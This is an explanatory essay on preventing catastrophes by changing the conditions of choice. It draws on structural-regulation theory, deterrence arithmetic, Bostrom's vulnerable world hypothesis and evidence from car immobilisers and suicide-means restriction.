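# Using Advanced AI to Make Catastrophic Actions Infeasible or Unprofitable

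## What does it mean to prevent catastrophe by changing the conditions of choice?

A structural intervention changes the physical, economic or institutional conditions of a choice without changing the chooser's values. A door lock is a familiar example. Advanced AI (systems able to do much of the work of skilled scientists and engineers) might supply the means to apply the same idea to much larger harms, such as engineered pandemics, attacks on computer networks and wars between major powers. The aim is to make an attack infeasible, meaning that the attacker, with the means at hand, cannot carry it out or cannot achieve its intended effect. A more modest aim is to make it unprofitable, meaning that it remains possible but leaves the attacker worse off than the best alternative would.

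Drunk driving shows how changing the conditions of choice differs from persuasion and punishment. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, states that 12,429 people in the United States died in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver was at or over the alcohol limit. That was about 30 percent of all road deaths. A government can ask people not to drink before they drive, as NHTSA does through education and media campaigns, and it can punish the drivers whom the police catch. It can also require carmakers to build a car that will not start for a drunk driver. Such a car prevents the trip even if the driver has ignored every campaign and does not care about the fine.

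Congress ordered such a car in 2021 and gave the agency three years to write the rule, with a possible extension. On 24 October 2026 The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026) reported that the agency had not even formally proposed one. The technology is the obstacle. NHTSA found nothing on the market that detects alcohol impairment accurately without some action by the driver. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and the agency reckons that even a detector with 99.9 percent accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of errors annually, by stranding sober drivers or letting drunk ones through. (A flat error of one in a thousand on every trip would come to 227 million.)

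### Fiat, structure and impossibility

The legal scholar Edward Cheng (2006), in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, calls the ordinary method of regulation "fiat", in which a legislature prohibits something and police and prosecutors pursue those who do it anyway. He calls the alternative "structure", which changes in advance the arrangements that make the behaviour possible. Suppose the post office collected letters in open wicker baskets and nosy neighbours kept stealing them. A legislature could respond by fiat, raising the penalty for mail theft and having an officer watch a few baskets, or by structure, requiring steel boxes roughly like the ones Americans have.

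Cheng then divides structure into two types. Type I makes enforcement easier, as does a surveillance camera or a box so solid that a thief must stand in the street with welding equipment to open it. Type II needs no policing. Most people can't open a steel box, for example, because they lack the tools. He concedes that the two types are poles on a continuum, and his own mailbox example fits both.

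Michael Rich argues in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013) that the far end of this continuum differs in kind from the rest. A steering-column lock makes a car harder to steal, which gives a thief a reason to leave it alone. A fine also gives him a reason, and both amount to a message that he "shouldn't" steal the car. Under what Rich calls an impossibility structure, the thief "can't" steal it, so nobody needs to persuade him not to.

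Rich defines impossibility structures by three characteristics. First, a government must be behind them, so a law requiring window bars on every home would count, but a homeowner's decision to bar her own windows would not. Second, they must aim to make the conduct practically impossible, not just unwise. A mandatory device that senses a red light and applies the brakes does this, while a camera that photographs every driver who runs the light is only very good deterrence. Third, they apply to everyone, with no prior finding that a particular person is dangerous. A mandate to fit all new cars with an ignition interlock (a device that tests the driver's breath before the engine will start) meets this condition, but a court order requiring a convicted drunk driver to fit one is traditional crime control.

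The requirement of a government mandate makes this narrower than infeasibility in general, since a software company can make an attack infeasible by repairing a flaw in its product without any mandate. The requirement also fits relations between states badly, because no government has the authority over other states that it has over its own drivers.

Whether an action is "effectively impossible" also depends on who is attempting it. Cheng's steel box does not stop a thief with an acetylene torch. Cheng accepts this because the box leaves only a determined few offenders, whom the police can deal with. That answer works well for stolen letters but much less well for a weapon that could kill millions, because the determined few may be the whole problem.

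### When an actor proceeds

It helps to have one rule for comparing all these measures. Schaub (2009), who writes about deterrence between states, describes an adversary who compares the expected value of defiance with the expected value of compliance. Written out, an actor proceeds if

pB − C − qF > A

where p is the chance of success, B the gain from success, C the cost of trying, q the chance of punishment, F the size of the punishment, and A the value of the best alternative.

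Suppose a thief is considering robbing a warehouse. The goods are worth 100 to him, and he has an even chance of getting them. Preparation costs 10. He has a 20 percent chance of a punishment he values at −50, and honest work over the same period would bring him 20. The left side is 50 − 10 − 10 = 30, which exceeds 20, so he goes ahead. Each measure below changes only one term.

| Measure | Term changed | pB − C − qF | A | Decision |
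|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 | 20 | Proceeds |
| Longer sentence | F from 50 to 150 | 10 | 20 | Holds back |
| More cameras | q from 0.2 to 0.5 | 15 | 20 | Holds back |
| Stronger doors | p from 0.5 to 0.3 | 10 | 20 | Holds back |
| Dearer tools | C from 10 to 25 | 15 | 20 | Holds back |
| Goods that are hard to resell | B from 100 to 70 | 15 | 20 | Holds back |
| Better-paid honest work | A from 20 to 35 | 30 | 35 | Holds back |

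Every option in the table works in theory, but the longer sentence is the least reliable in practice. Under the rule, tripling the punishment is equivalent to tripling the chance of punishment, but people apparently don't respond to the two equally. Cheng cites research in which a 50 percent chance of punishment had some deterrent effect and a 10 percent chance had almost none, and he concludes that heavier penalties cannot make up for a low chance of being punished.

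The rule also gives a break-even chance of success, (A + C + qF) / B. For the thief it is 40/100, so he gives up once his odds fall below 40 percent. For someone who values success at 10,000 and is indifferent to punishment, the term qF drops out and the break-even chance is 30/10,000, or 0.3 percent. Stronger doors that cut the odds from 50 percent to 30 percent will not deter this person. Even holding the odds at 0.3 percent leaves a substantial risk if there are many such people. If a hundred of them each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26 percent.

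Making a catastrophic action unprofitable prevents it only as long as actors calculate correctly and care about the incentives. If the action is infeasible, some people will still try it, but they will fail.

### Denial, punishment and where to intervene

Strategists have long called two of these routes deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on denial strategies, takes the distinction from a 1961 work by Snyder. Punishment threatens an aggressor with losses far greater than anything it could gain by conquest. Denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. In Schaub's terms, a denial threat reduces the benefits of defiance and a punishment threat raises its costs, so denial lowers pB and punishment raises qF.

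Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* explains denial through the example of securing a car with cameras, with anti-theft devices, or by leaving nothing valuable inside. These measures affect different terms, which the example groups together. Leaving nothing valuable inside lowers B, an anti-theft device lowers p, and a camera acts mainly through q, which makes it closer to punishment. Swan also notes that thieves will probably turn to easier targets. This is important for the rule because A includes stealing the next car if it is unlocked, so protecting one car does not necessarily prevent a theft. Criminologists call this displacement, the shift of blocked harm to another target, method, place or time.

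Denial as a form of *deterrence* depends on what attackers believe. They decide whether to attack using their own estimate of p, the chance of success, but the real p determines whether the attack works. A secret missile defence discourages nobody but may still bring missiles down, while a convincing fake discourages attackers even though it would stop nothing. Punishment offers no such protection when deterrence fails, because the harm has already happened by then. After a large enough catastrophe, there may be no one left to punish or to carry out the punishment.

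A structural measure can intervene at three points:

- **Block the act.** The car does not start, so the drunk driver never reaches the road.
- **Defeat its effect.** The act goes ahead and the harm does not follow. An extortionist scrambles a hospital's files and the hospital restores them from a clean copy.
- **Remove its relative gain.** The act and its effect both remain possible, but something else pays at least as well. New York once reduced the cash that bus drivers carried by having passengers pay with tokens. Anyone could still rob a driver; there was just less to take. Making the honest alternative more attractive has the same result from the other side.

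If success means achieving the intended effect, blocking the act and defeating its effect both push p towards zero, but they make very different demands on the defender. Blocking an act requires recognising it in time, which often means watching people. Defeating the effect doesn't require knowing who is attacking or why. Removing the gain requires guessing correctly what the attacker wants, and it fails against someone who wants the destruction itself and would accept no substitute.

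### Hard cases

A tax on a harmful activity is a structural intervention that raises C without relying on anyone's conscience. A fine for the same activity falls only on people who are caught, so it belongs under qF. A tax can make an action unprofitable but not infeasible, since anyone rich or determined enough will pay and carry on. And a tax that people can easily dodge is only fiat. Governments addressed this problem with income tax by requiring employers to withhold it from wages, and Cheng uses withholding as his example of structure succeeding.

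**A default setting** leaves every option open and adds only the effort of choosing another. Rich counts default rules among the structural controls that governments already use in areas such as personal finance and employment. Defaults barely change C in the rule, yet they encourage different behaviour, which is a good reason not to read the rule as a description of how people think. They suit harms that come from carelessness, but a person who intends harm will change the setting.

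**A treaty with inspectors** is a mixed case. The bare promise not to build a weapon is fiat, usually with weaker enforcement than any domestic law. Inspectors raise q, the chance that a cheat is punished, which puts the treaty near Cheng's Type I. Cheating stays possible, and exposure matters little unless other states act on it. The Police Foundation's *Modes of Prevention* (2026), a British think tank's framework for reducing crime, raises the same worry about shops, where guards and cameras become much less effective once offenders decide that getting caught has no consequences. If inspections also give other states time to prepare, they can lower p as well as raise q.

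**A vaccine** blocks the effect of an attack. Someone can still release a pathogen among immune people, but it will cause only a small outbreak or none. The measure is structural because it does not change what the attacker wants. It is not an impossibility structure in Rich's sense, even where a government makes vaccination compulsory, because the forbidden conduct is the release, which the vaccine does not prevent. The vaccine lowers p only for attackers who use a pathogen it covers.

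**A drug that removes the desire to harm** does not count as changing the conditions of choice. Rich mentions such drugs, including "chemical castration" for sexual offenders, when he describes how medicine might make traditional crimes impossible, but they fit his own definition poorly. He writes that an impossibility structure targets conduct and does not aim to change how the potential offender decides, and a drug that removes a motive does change that. If a court orders the drug only for convicted offenders, it also fails his requirement that the measure apply to everyone. The Police Foundation's framework treats making a crime difficult or impossible as a separate mode of prevention from reducing people's propensity to commit it.

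A drug that ends the thief's interest in the goods lowers B, and so does making the goods hard to resell, so the arithmetic alone doesn't distinguish them. But making the goods hard to resell also deters the next would-be thief, while the drug works only on people who take it. Its makers would have to find and treat each dangerous person, including those who refuse. Persuasion has the same problem, because it also relies on changing what each person wants.

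Changing the conditions of choice can also change values over time. Both Cheng and Rich expect that once almost nobody does something, people may come to see it as unacceptable. Cheng adds that the reverse could happen, because people might stop policing themselves if a machine does it for them, and he leaves the question to further research. Either way, the change in values is a by-product, since the steel box protects the letters whether or not people come to think worse of stealing them.

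## Why not rely on persuading people to choose better?

Almost nobody wants to kill a million people, and better schools or timely psychiatric care might reduce the number who do. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that reducing that group would do little to prevent the worst catastrophes. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can uninvent a technology once it has been drawn.

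The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, Bostrom claims that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make devastation "extremely likely" for any civilization that has not moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (1.2 billion people in a world of 8 billion) or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, 15 percent is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic prevention.

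The "semi-anarchic default condition" is roughly the world as it is now. Bostrom gives it three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
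- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest. A few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines an "easy nukes" world where it took only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Hundreds of people might then each destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. He calls this a Type 1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably devastate civilization. A more destructive technology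 can create this vulnerability even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, civilization would probably fall within a few years.

A Type 2a vulnerability can lead to catastrophe even if no one involved is a fanatic. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, helped greatly by missile submarines. In Bostrom's hypothetical "safe first strike" case, submarines are instead easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first would have come through relatively unharmed while the other was destroyed, so mutual fear could have started a war that neither side wanted.

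In "worse global warming", the Type 2b case, no single actor can do much damage. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that the world faces 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of 3. Each driver or factory owner would add a tiny amount to the total, for ordinary reasons such as money and convenience.

Type 0 covers accidents. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how part of the fuel would behave. Bostrom's example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment sets off a process that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their analysis could contain a hidden error, as the Castle Bravo calculation did. An accident counts as Type 0 only if the people in charge would have gone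 ahead even with perfect coordination, because they believed the benefits outweighed the risks. If a government runs a known risk only because it fears that a rival will get there first, the vulnerability is Type 2a.

### Why halving the number of attackers might barely help

Bostrom's case against relying on changed preferences is strongest for Type 1. It has four steps:

1. In any large population, a small fraction of people would use a weapon of mass destruction if they could. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and is undeterrable. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide.
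2. Once the weapon is easy to make, those people can get it.
3. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. It could be thousands or just one.
4. Persuasion averts devastation only if it brings the number of attackers below the number it takes.

Suppose a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people. Bostrom considers it roughly equally likely that the true number is one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The table shows how many attackers it would take to kill 1.2 billion people in each case, assuming that each attacker succeeds once and no victim is counted twice.

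| Deaths one attacker can cause | Attackers it takes to reach 1.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 2 |
| Everyone | 1 |

Persuading half of the 8,000 would leave 4,000, which is enough to cause devastation in every row. Averting devastation would require persuading more than 85 percent of them in the first row and more than 98.5 percent in the second.

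Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type 1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. He does not show the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. He assumes that the number of attackers it takes is spread evenly in log space, so it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000. Let R be the size of the residual, and suppose the world is vulnerable, so that the number it takes lies somewhere between 1 and R. Halving R removes only the cases between R/2 and R. The fraction of the risk that disappears is

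log₁₀(2) / log₁₀(R) = 0.30 / log₁₀(R)

If R is 1,000, the range covers three orders of magnitude. Halving R removes 0.30 of an order of magnitude, which cuts the risk by 10 percent. If R is a million, the range covers six orders of magnitude, and halving R cuts the risk by 5 percent. For 8,000 people, the cut is about 8 percent. To halve the *risk*, persuasion would have to reduce the residual from 8,000 people to its square root, about 90, which means winning over 99 percent of them.

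This result depends on attacks usually succeeding. In the previous section's example, a hundred people each had a 0.3 percent chance of success, which made the chance of at least one success about 26 percent. With fifty people it is about 14 percent, so if one success is enough for catastrophe, halving the number of attackers nearly halves the risk. Persuasion therefore helps least when the weapon is easy to use, and much more once some structural measure has made each attempt likely to fail.

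Persuading people to leave a dangerous idea alone is also hard in practice. In the easy-nukes world, Szilard wants other physicists to stop publishing. If he doesn't explain why, few will listen, but if he does, he spreads the secret. The real Szilard partly succeeded in persuading colleagues to hold back work on fission before the war, but others objected that they wanted their results in journals or that openness was sacred in science.

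### Small temptations

Persuasion is difficult for Type 2b because so many people would have to change. Bostrom imagines an action that saves anyone who takes it a fraction X of their annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He thinks a small X, perhaps less than 1 percent, would tempt half the population. If a great moral campaign doubled the X needed from 1 percent to 2 percent, it would save civilization only if the technology happened to offer a gain between 1 and 2 percent.

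He bases this low figure on how little most people give to global charity. But he concedes that people might sacrifice much more to avoid contributing to a disaster than to do an equivalent amount of good, so the true threshold could be well above 1 percent. Even so, the campaign helps only when the gain falls between the old threshold and the new one.

### What the decision rule recommends

Under the rule in the previous section, an actor proceeds if pB − C − qF > A. Someone in the apocalyptic residual puts an enormous value on B and doesn't care about F. Bostrom notes that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught. Paying them to do something else is no more likely to work, since A would have to match B. The remaining option is to make the action infeasible, by denying them the means or by pushing p, the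 chance of success, close to zero.

Ordinary people are much easier to influence. Suppose someone who earns $30,000 can save 3 percent of it, or $900, by doing something slightly destructive. Persuading them to give up as much as 2 percent of their income, or $600, to avoid doing harm would not stop them. A $1,000 tax on the action would, and so would a harmless alternative that saved them $1,000. Neither measure has to work on everyone. In the "worse global warming" scenario, Bostrom writes, governments can hold polluters accountable afterwards and can tolerate a few who evade enforcement.

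For states that could safely strike first, the important term is A, the value of waiting. Suppose a government values peace at 0, suffering a first strike at −1,000, and launching one at −100, because of fallout and economic collapse. If it sees a 20 percent chance that its rival is about to attack, waiting is worth −200, so it attacks. If both sides have weapons that survive a first strike, attacking brings retaliation and is worth about −1,000. Waiting is then better unless the rival's attack is certain, even though the government's values haven't changed.

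Better values or incentives would not prevent Type 0 accidents. The experimenters already want a good outcome, and they proceed because they underestimate the risk. A tax or a ban could stop them, but someone would first have to know which experiment to stop. Measures that block the harm itself, as a vaccine does, work whether the cause was malice or a mistake, but only if somebody foresaw the danger. More caution among the first people to use the technology could help, but Bostrom points out that less cautious people might follow them.

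Bostrom concludes that *general* protection would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. This is a separate and more contested claim. Someone can accept that persuasion is too weak for Type 1 and still hope to make particular attacks fail without monitoring everyone.

### Where persuasion still matters

Persuasion has the best chance of working in the case of the safe first strike. If the government in the example came to think that its rival had only a 5 percent chance of attacking, waiting would be worth −50 and the government would hold back. Bostrom says the situation would be far less alarming if the rivals saw each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing a handful of governments is hard, but he considers it easier than changing almost every member of the apocalyptic residual.

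Governments change, however, and the goodwill has to last from one government to the next. The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* presents Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords as an early version of Bostrom's idea. Russell said that making war rare was not enough and that the world had to abolish it. Even a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year adds up to about a 63 percent chance over a century.

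Bostrom also thinks it would help to screen staff more closely in the few laboratories that could use a dangerous new biotechnology at first. He discusses this under preference modification because it changes the mix of motives among the people with access. But screening changes only who gets into the lab and doesn't change anyone's values, so it counts as a structural intervention. It would protect us for a few years at most if the technology then became easy enough for everyone else to use.

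Perhaps the most important role for persuasion is in building structures in the first place. Somebody has to vote for the tax. Fortunately, supporting a tax takes less altruism than giving up the gain voluntarily. A person who abstains alone loses 3 percent of their income and changes almost nothing, while a person who votes for a binding rule accepts the same loss in return for everyone else's restraint. Bostrom makes a related point in a note: if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might shift into a more cooperative state that supports stronger governance. (He mentions "moral enhancement", the deliberate improvement of people's moral dispositions, in this connection.)

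The record of such cooperation between states is mixed, and it shows that wanting to prevent a catastrophe is not enough to produce agreement on how to do it. The Montreal Protocol curbed the industrial chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Nuclear disarmament has been much less successful. Both superpowers accepted that the danger was real, but decades of effort reduced it only modestly.

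### Is the world vulnerable at all?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is sceptical of the claim that small groups are becoming more dangerous, because he has yet to see a data series showing it for any kind of harm. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the lethality of weapons had risen steeply but that an AK-47 and a nuclear bomb were about equal per dollar, and that heavier weapons needed large support teams. (One of Hanson's readers objected that a thief does not pay for the weapon he steals.)

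The lack of a trend is a good reason not to assume that a black ball is close. It is weaker evidence that none exists, because a discovery can break a trend abruptly. For example, people could not have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of bombs up to 1944. Kelly and Sandberg also wrote before the arrival of the AI systems whose effect on small groups is now in question.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". He argues that if policymakers plan around extreme scenarios that call for more government, they should also consider extreme scenarios in which government is the problem. Bostrom largely agrees, and says that his argument is one consideration in favour of stronger governance but doesn't settle whether it would be better overall.

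The hypothesis may also be impossible to test. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that it concerns all possible future technologies, far more than anyone could explore. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such dangerous capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear. He replies that an untestable claim can still be more or less plausible, and imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of thinly coated magnesium. Its inhabitants would never have seen fire and would find the idea absurd until they learned enough chemistry, after which anyone could set the surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this planet, but the example shows why the absence of past disasters is only limited reassurance.

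Nielsen also argues that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings as well as on physics. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade, and a pathogen's effect depends on the immunity of the people exposed to it. This makes the hypothesis less bleak, since new defences could remove a vulnerability. Bostrom allows for this too, but warns that adequate defence against some weapons may be impossible.

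In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen considers a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligent AI to help make a weapon. If the AI refuses because it has good values, those values are a structural barrier for the cultist, who still wants the weapon but can't get the AI's help. Nielsen accepts that developers have had some success in training AI systems to refuse dangerous requests. But someone has to decide which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and his earlier notes add that safe AI is not enough if bad actors can build their own AI. The Type 1 problem therefore applies to AI systems as it does to people, and giving good values to most systems does not solve it if one willing system is enough.

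In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković adds to Bostrom's proposals more than he criticizes them. He thinks the debate has paid too little attention to what puts people in the apocalyptic residual, whose membership changes over time, and he suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of them. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If he is right, oppressive surveillance could create some of the people it is supposed to catch, and deradicalization would help. However, his main illustration is fictional, and he admits that the residual may never reach zero. Bostrom's arithmetic also applies when the number of attackers grows. If the weapon is easy to use, doubling the number adds only about as much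 risk as halving it removes. Radicalization matters much more when most attacks fail.

Ćirković also wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, so that society can identify the catastrophically dangerous ones and avoid developing them. Bostrom agrees that some inventions show signs of danger before they are developed. But a good map would also help attackers, and Bostrom warns that assessing risks can itself spread dangerous information.

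David Manheim (2020) argues in *The fragile world hypothesis* that a certain type of complexity makes societies fragile, perhaps inevitably, so the threat may not require an attacker. The EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* defines the idea as the claim that indefinite technological development makes a shock large enough for complete collapse almost certain. This is a problem for structural measures as well as for persuasion, because safeguards also add complexity. If every hospital restores its files from the same backup service, one failure can affect them all. The best reply is that complexity can also add redundancy. Hospitals are safer with two independent backup services than with one, even though two are more complicated.

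## Has removing the means or the profit worked before?

In the early 1970s, researchers at the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for the police, began to study how opportunity affects crime. Ronald Clarke, who led much of this work, wanted to reduce opportunities for crime rather than change offenders' characters. In *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?*, Clarke (2012) recalls that criminologists found this highly contentious and that critics expected the crimes to move elsewhere. His approach, situational crime prevention, gained support in Britain in the late 1970s and 1980s. According to the Police Foundation, crime was rising at the time and the public had lost confidence in the prison and rehabilitation system. Research on situational crime prevention has since produced much of the evidence on whether structural interventions work.

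### How situational prevention works

The approach assumes that opportunity is itself a cause of crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 9* repeats a thought experiment by the British researchers Gloria Laycock and Nick Tilley, in which a country gives up all its locks, ticket checks and baggage screening. Anyone who expects crime to rise in that country already accepts that opportunity is a cause. Schneier (2016), in *Situational Awareness and Crime Prevention*, quotes Clarke's complaint that policy aimed at the offender deals with "only half the problem", while manufacturers keep making goods that are easy to steal.

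Offenders also respond to perceived costs and benefits. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) defines a crime opportunity as any situation in which the perceived benefits of offending outweigh the perceived costs. This definition is close to the decision rule in the first section.

The last premise is that prevention has to be specific. *Transforming Piecemeal Social Engineering into "Grand" Crime Prevention Policy* (Freilich and Newman, 2015) describes how analysts take one type of crime, list in order the steps it requires (its "script") and look for a step they can block. A teenager who takes a car for a joyride and a gang that ships cars abroad both commit car theft, but their scripts have little in common.

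Clarke and his colleagues eventually listed twenty-five techniques in five families. The examples and matching terms of the rule below are only illustrations.

| Family | Example | Main term changed |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | A lock on the steering column | C and p |
| Increase the risk | A camera in a car park | q |
| Reduce the reward | Tokens instead of cash on a bus | B |
| Reduce provocations | Separate stands for rival football fans | None directly |
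| Remove excuses | A clear sign showing the speed limit | None directly |

The last two families target anger and self-justification in the moment, so they would probably do little to stop someone who has planned a mass killing for months.

### Immobilisers and car theft

An electronic immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting without the right key. The European Union required one in every new passenger car from October 1998, and manufacturers began fitting them before the deadline. In the Netherlands the share of new cars with the device rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998.

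In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) used the regulation as a natural experiment, because whether it applied to a car depended only on when the car was built. People who choose to buy a security device may face a higher risk of theft than people who don't, which would bias a simple comparison between them. They compared theft rates for 24 models between 1995 and 2008, allowing for the model, its age, the calendar year and the year of manufacture. Different models got the device in different years, which helped separate its effect from the general trend.

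An earlier version of *The engine immobiliser* (2016) found that the device cut a car's risk of theft by 72 percent. It also found that the theft rate of older cars without the device rose by 26 percent, though it described this estimate as not very precise. Subtracting the increase from the reduction gives a net reduction of 46 percent, so about a third of the protection came from shifting thefts to older cars. The published version puts the net reduction at 40 percent. It calculates that preventing one theft costs about 1,700 euros, since the device has to be fitted to 34 cars at 50 euros each.

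General Motors introduced an immobiliser in 1986 and over the next eight years fitted it to most of the models that thieves stole most often. Farrell compared some of these with similar American models that did not have it. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, thefts per 1,000 new cars fell from 9.5 to 2.1 for the models with the immobiliser and only from 4.5 to 4.3 for those without it.

Farrell concludes that immobilisers caused the entire 80 percent fall in the American vehicle theft rate between 1990 and 2020. His comparison is good evidence that immobilisers protected the cars that had them, but it can't show what caused a national trend over thirty years. Other researchers have credited immobilisers with only about half of the declines in Britain and Australia. Farrell replies that they overlooked devices fitted before the legal deadlines or added later to older cars.

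The protection also needed constant renewal. At first Dutch thieves had to steal the key or haul the car away on a truck, but after about ten years some of them learned to reprogram the car's electronics. General Motors replaced its system several times, and British industry standards went through six generations of immobiliser between 1993 and 2014. In the 2020s a security flaw in Hyundai and Kia cars caused a new spike in American thefts, which the manufacturers tried to end with a software update.

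### Household gas and pesticides

Suicide is a much harder test than car theft, because most car thieves can do without the car. In the 1960s and early 1970s, Britain progressively removed carbon monoxide from its household gas, which accounted for 40 percent of suicides in England and Wales in 1963. By 1975 domestic gas had almost disappeared as a cause. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that total suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides continued to rise in most other European countries.

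These figures allow a rough check for displacement. Forty percent of 5,714 is about 2,290 deaths, and the total fell by 2,021, so deaths by all other methods rose by about 270 at most, far fewer than the number that disappeared.

In *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, Kreitman (1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group, in step with the carbon monoxide content of the gas. He thought neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced this pattern. But he also found that suicides by other methods had generally increased, markedly in some groups.

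The offset was larger elsewhere. The systematic review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* reports that the overall suicide rate fell 33 percent in England and Wales between 1962–63 and 1970–71, but only 10 percent in Scotland between 1962 and 1975. Scottish gas suicides fell by 4.0 per 100,000 people and the overall rate by 0.9, so a rise in other methods offset about three quarters of the reduction. In Northern Ireland, the overall rate fell until 1973, then rose well above its starting point during a period of civil disorder.

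Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, concluded that suicides by other methods rose in Scotland and the Netherlands at the same time as gas became less toxic, but not because of it. Research on unemployment gives this some support. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicides by other methods from 1955 to 1980, so those deaths might have risen anyway. But two series that rise for other reasons will also correlate, and Kreitman and Platt think the link is complex and probably indirect. The English figures are strong evidence that removing a common means can save lives, but the Scottish figures leave real doubt about how many.

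Restrictions on highly toxic pesticides had a similar effect in Sri Lanka, a very different country from Britain. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, an analysis of police and hospital data, found that after the restrictions, deaths from self-poisoning fell and deaths by another method rose, by different amounts in different groups. The rise was small compared with the fall, so the overall suicide rate dropped markedly. As in Britain, the evidence comes from national trends, which many other things can influence.

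*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains why people who cannot use one method often do not turn to another. Suicidal crises are usually short, so a delay can last until the danger has passed. When people do switch, more of them survive if the alternative is less lethal.

### The seat-belt interlock

A structural measure can also fail because the public rejects it. In the 1970s the American road-safety agency NHTSA briefly required every new car to have an interlock that prevented driving without a seat belt. Rich describes the public outcry, with complaints of "Big Brotherism". Congress responded by forbidding the Department of Transportation to require the device.

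An immobiliser frustrates only thieves, and an owner with the right key hardly notices it. The interlock, by contrast, obstructed ordinary drivers on ordinary trips, mostly to protect them from their own choices. Changing the gas supply removed a danger and still left people with gas to cook on. A measure seems more likely to last if its burden falls on the people it is meant to stop, so any detector that strands sober drivers seems less likely to last.

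### How much of the harm moves?

If displacement were complete, so that every blocked offender did the same harm elsewhere, situational prevention would achieve nothing except a change of victims.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, examined 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention projects. These included 574 checks for displacement or its opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also falls among targets that the project did not protect. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the checks and diffusion in 27 percent. In the 13 evaluations that allowed an overall assessment, displacement tended to be smaller than the original gain.

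The first figure, 26 percent, is the share of observations in which some displacement appeared, whatever its size, not the share of blocked crime that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* says that two reviewers independently recorded whether there was evidence "consistent with" each effect, and it recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. The 102 evaluations came from a collection of more than 200, and the rest had not looked for either effect. Evaluators can also miss crime that moves to a distant town or changes into something they aren't counting.

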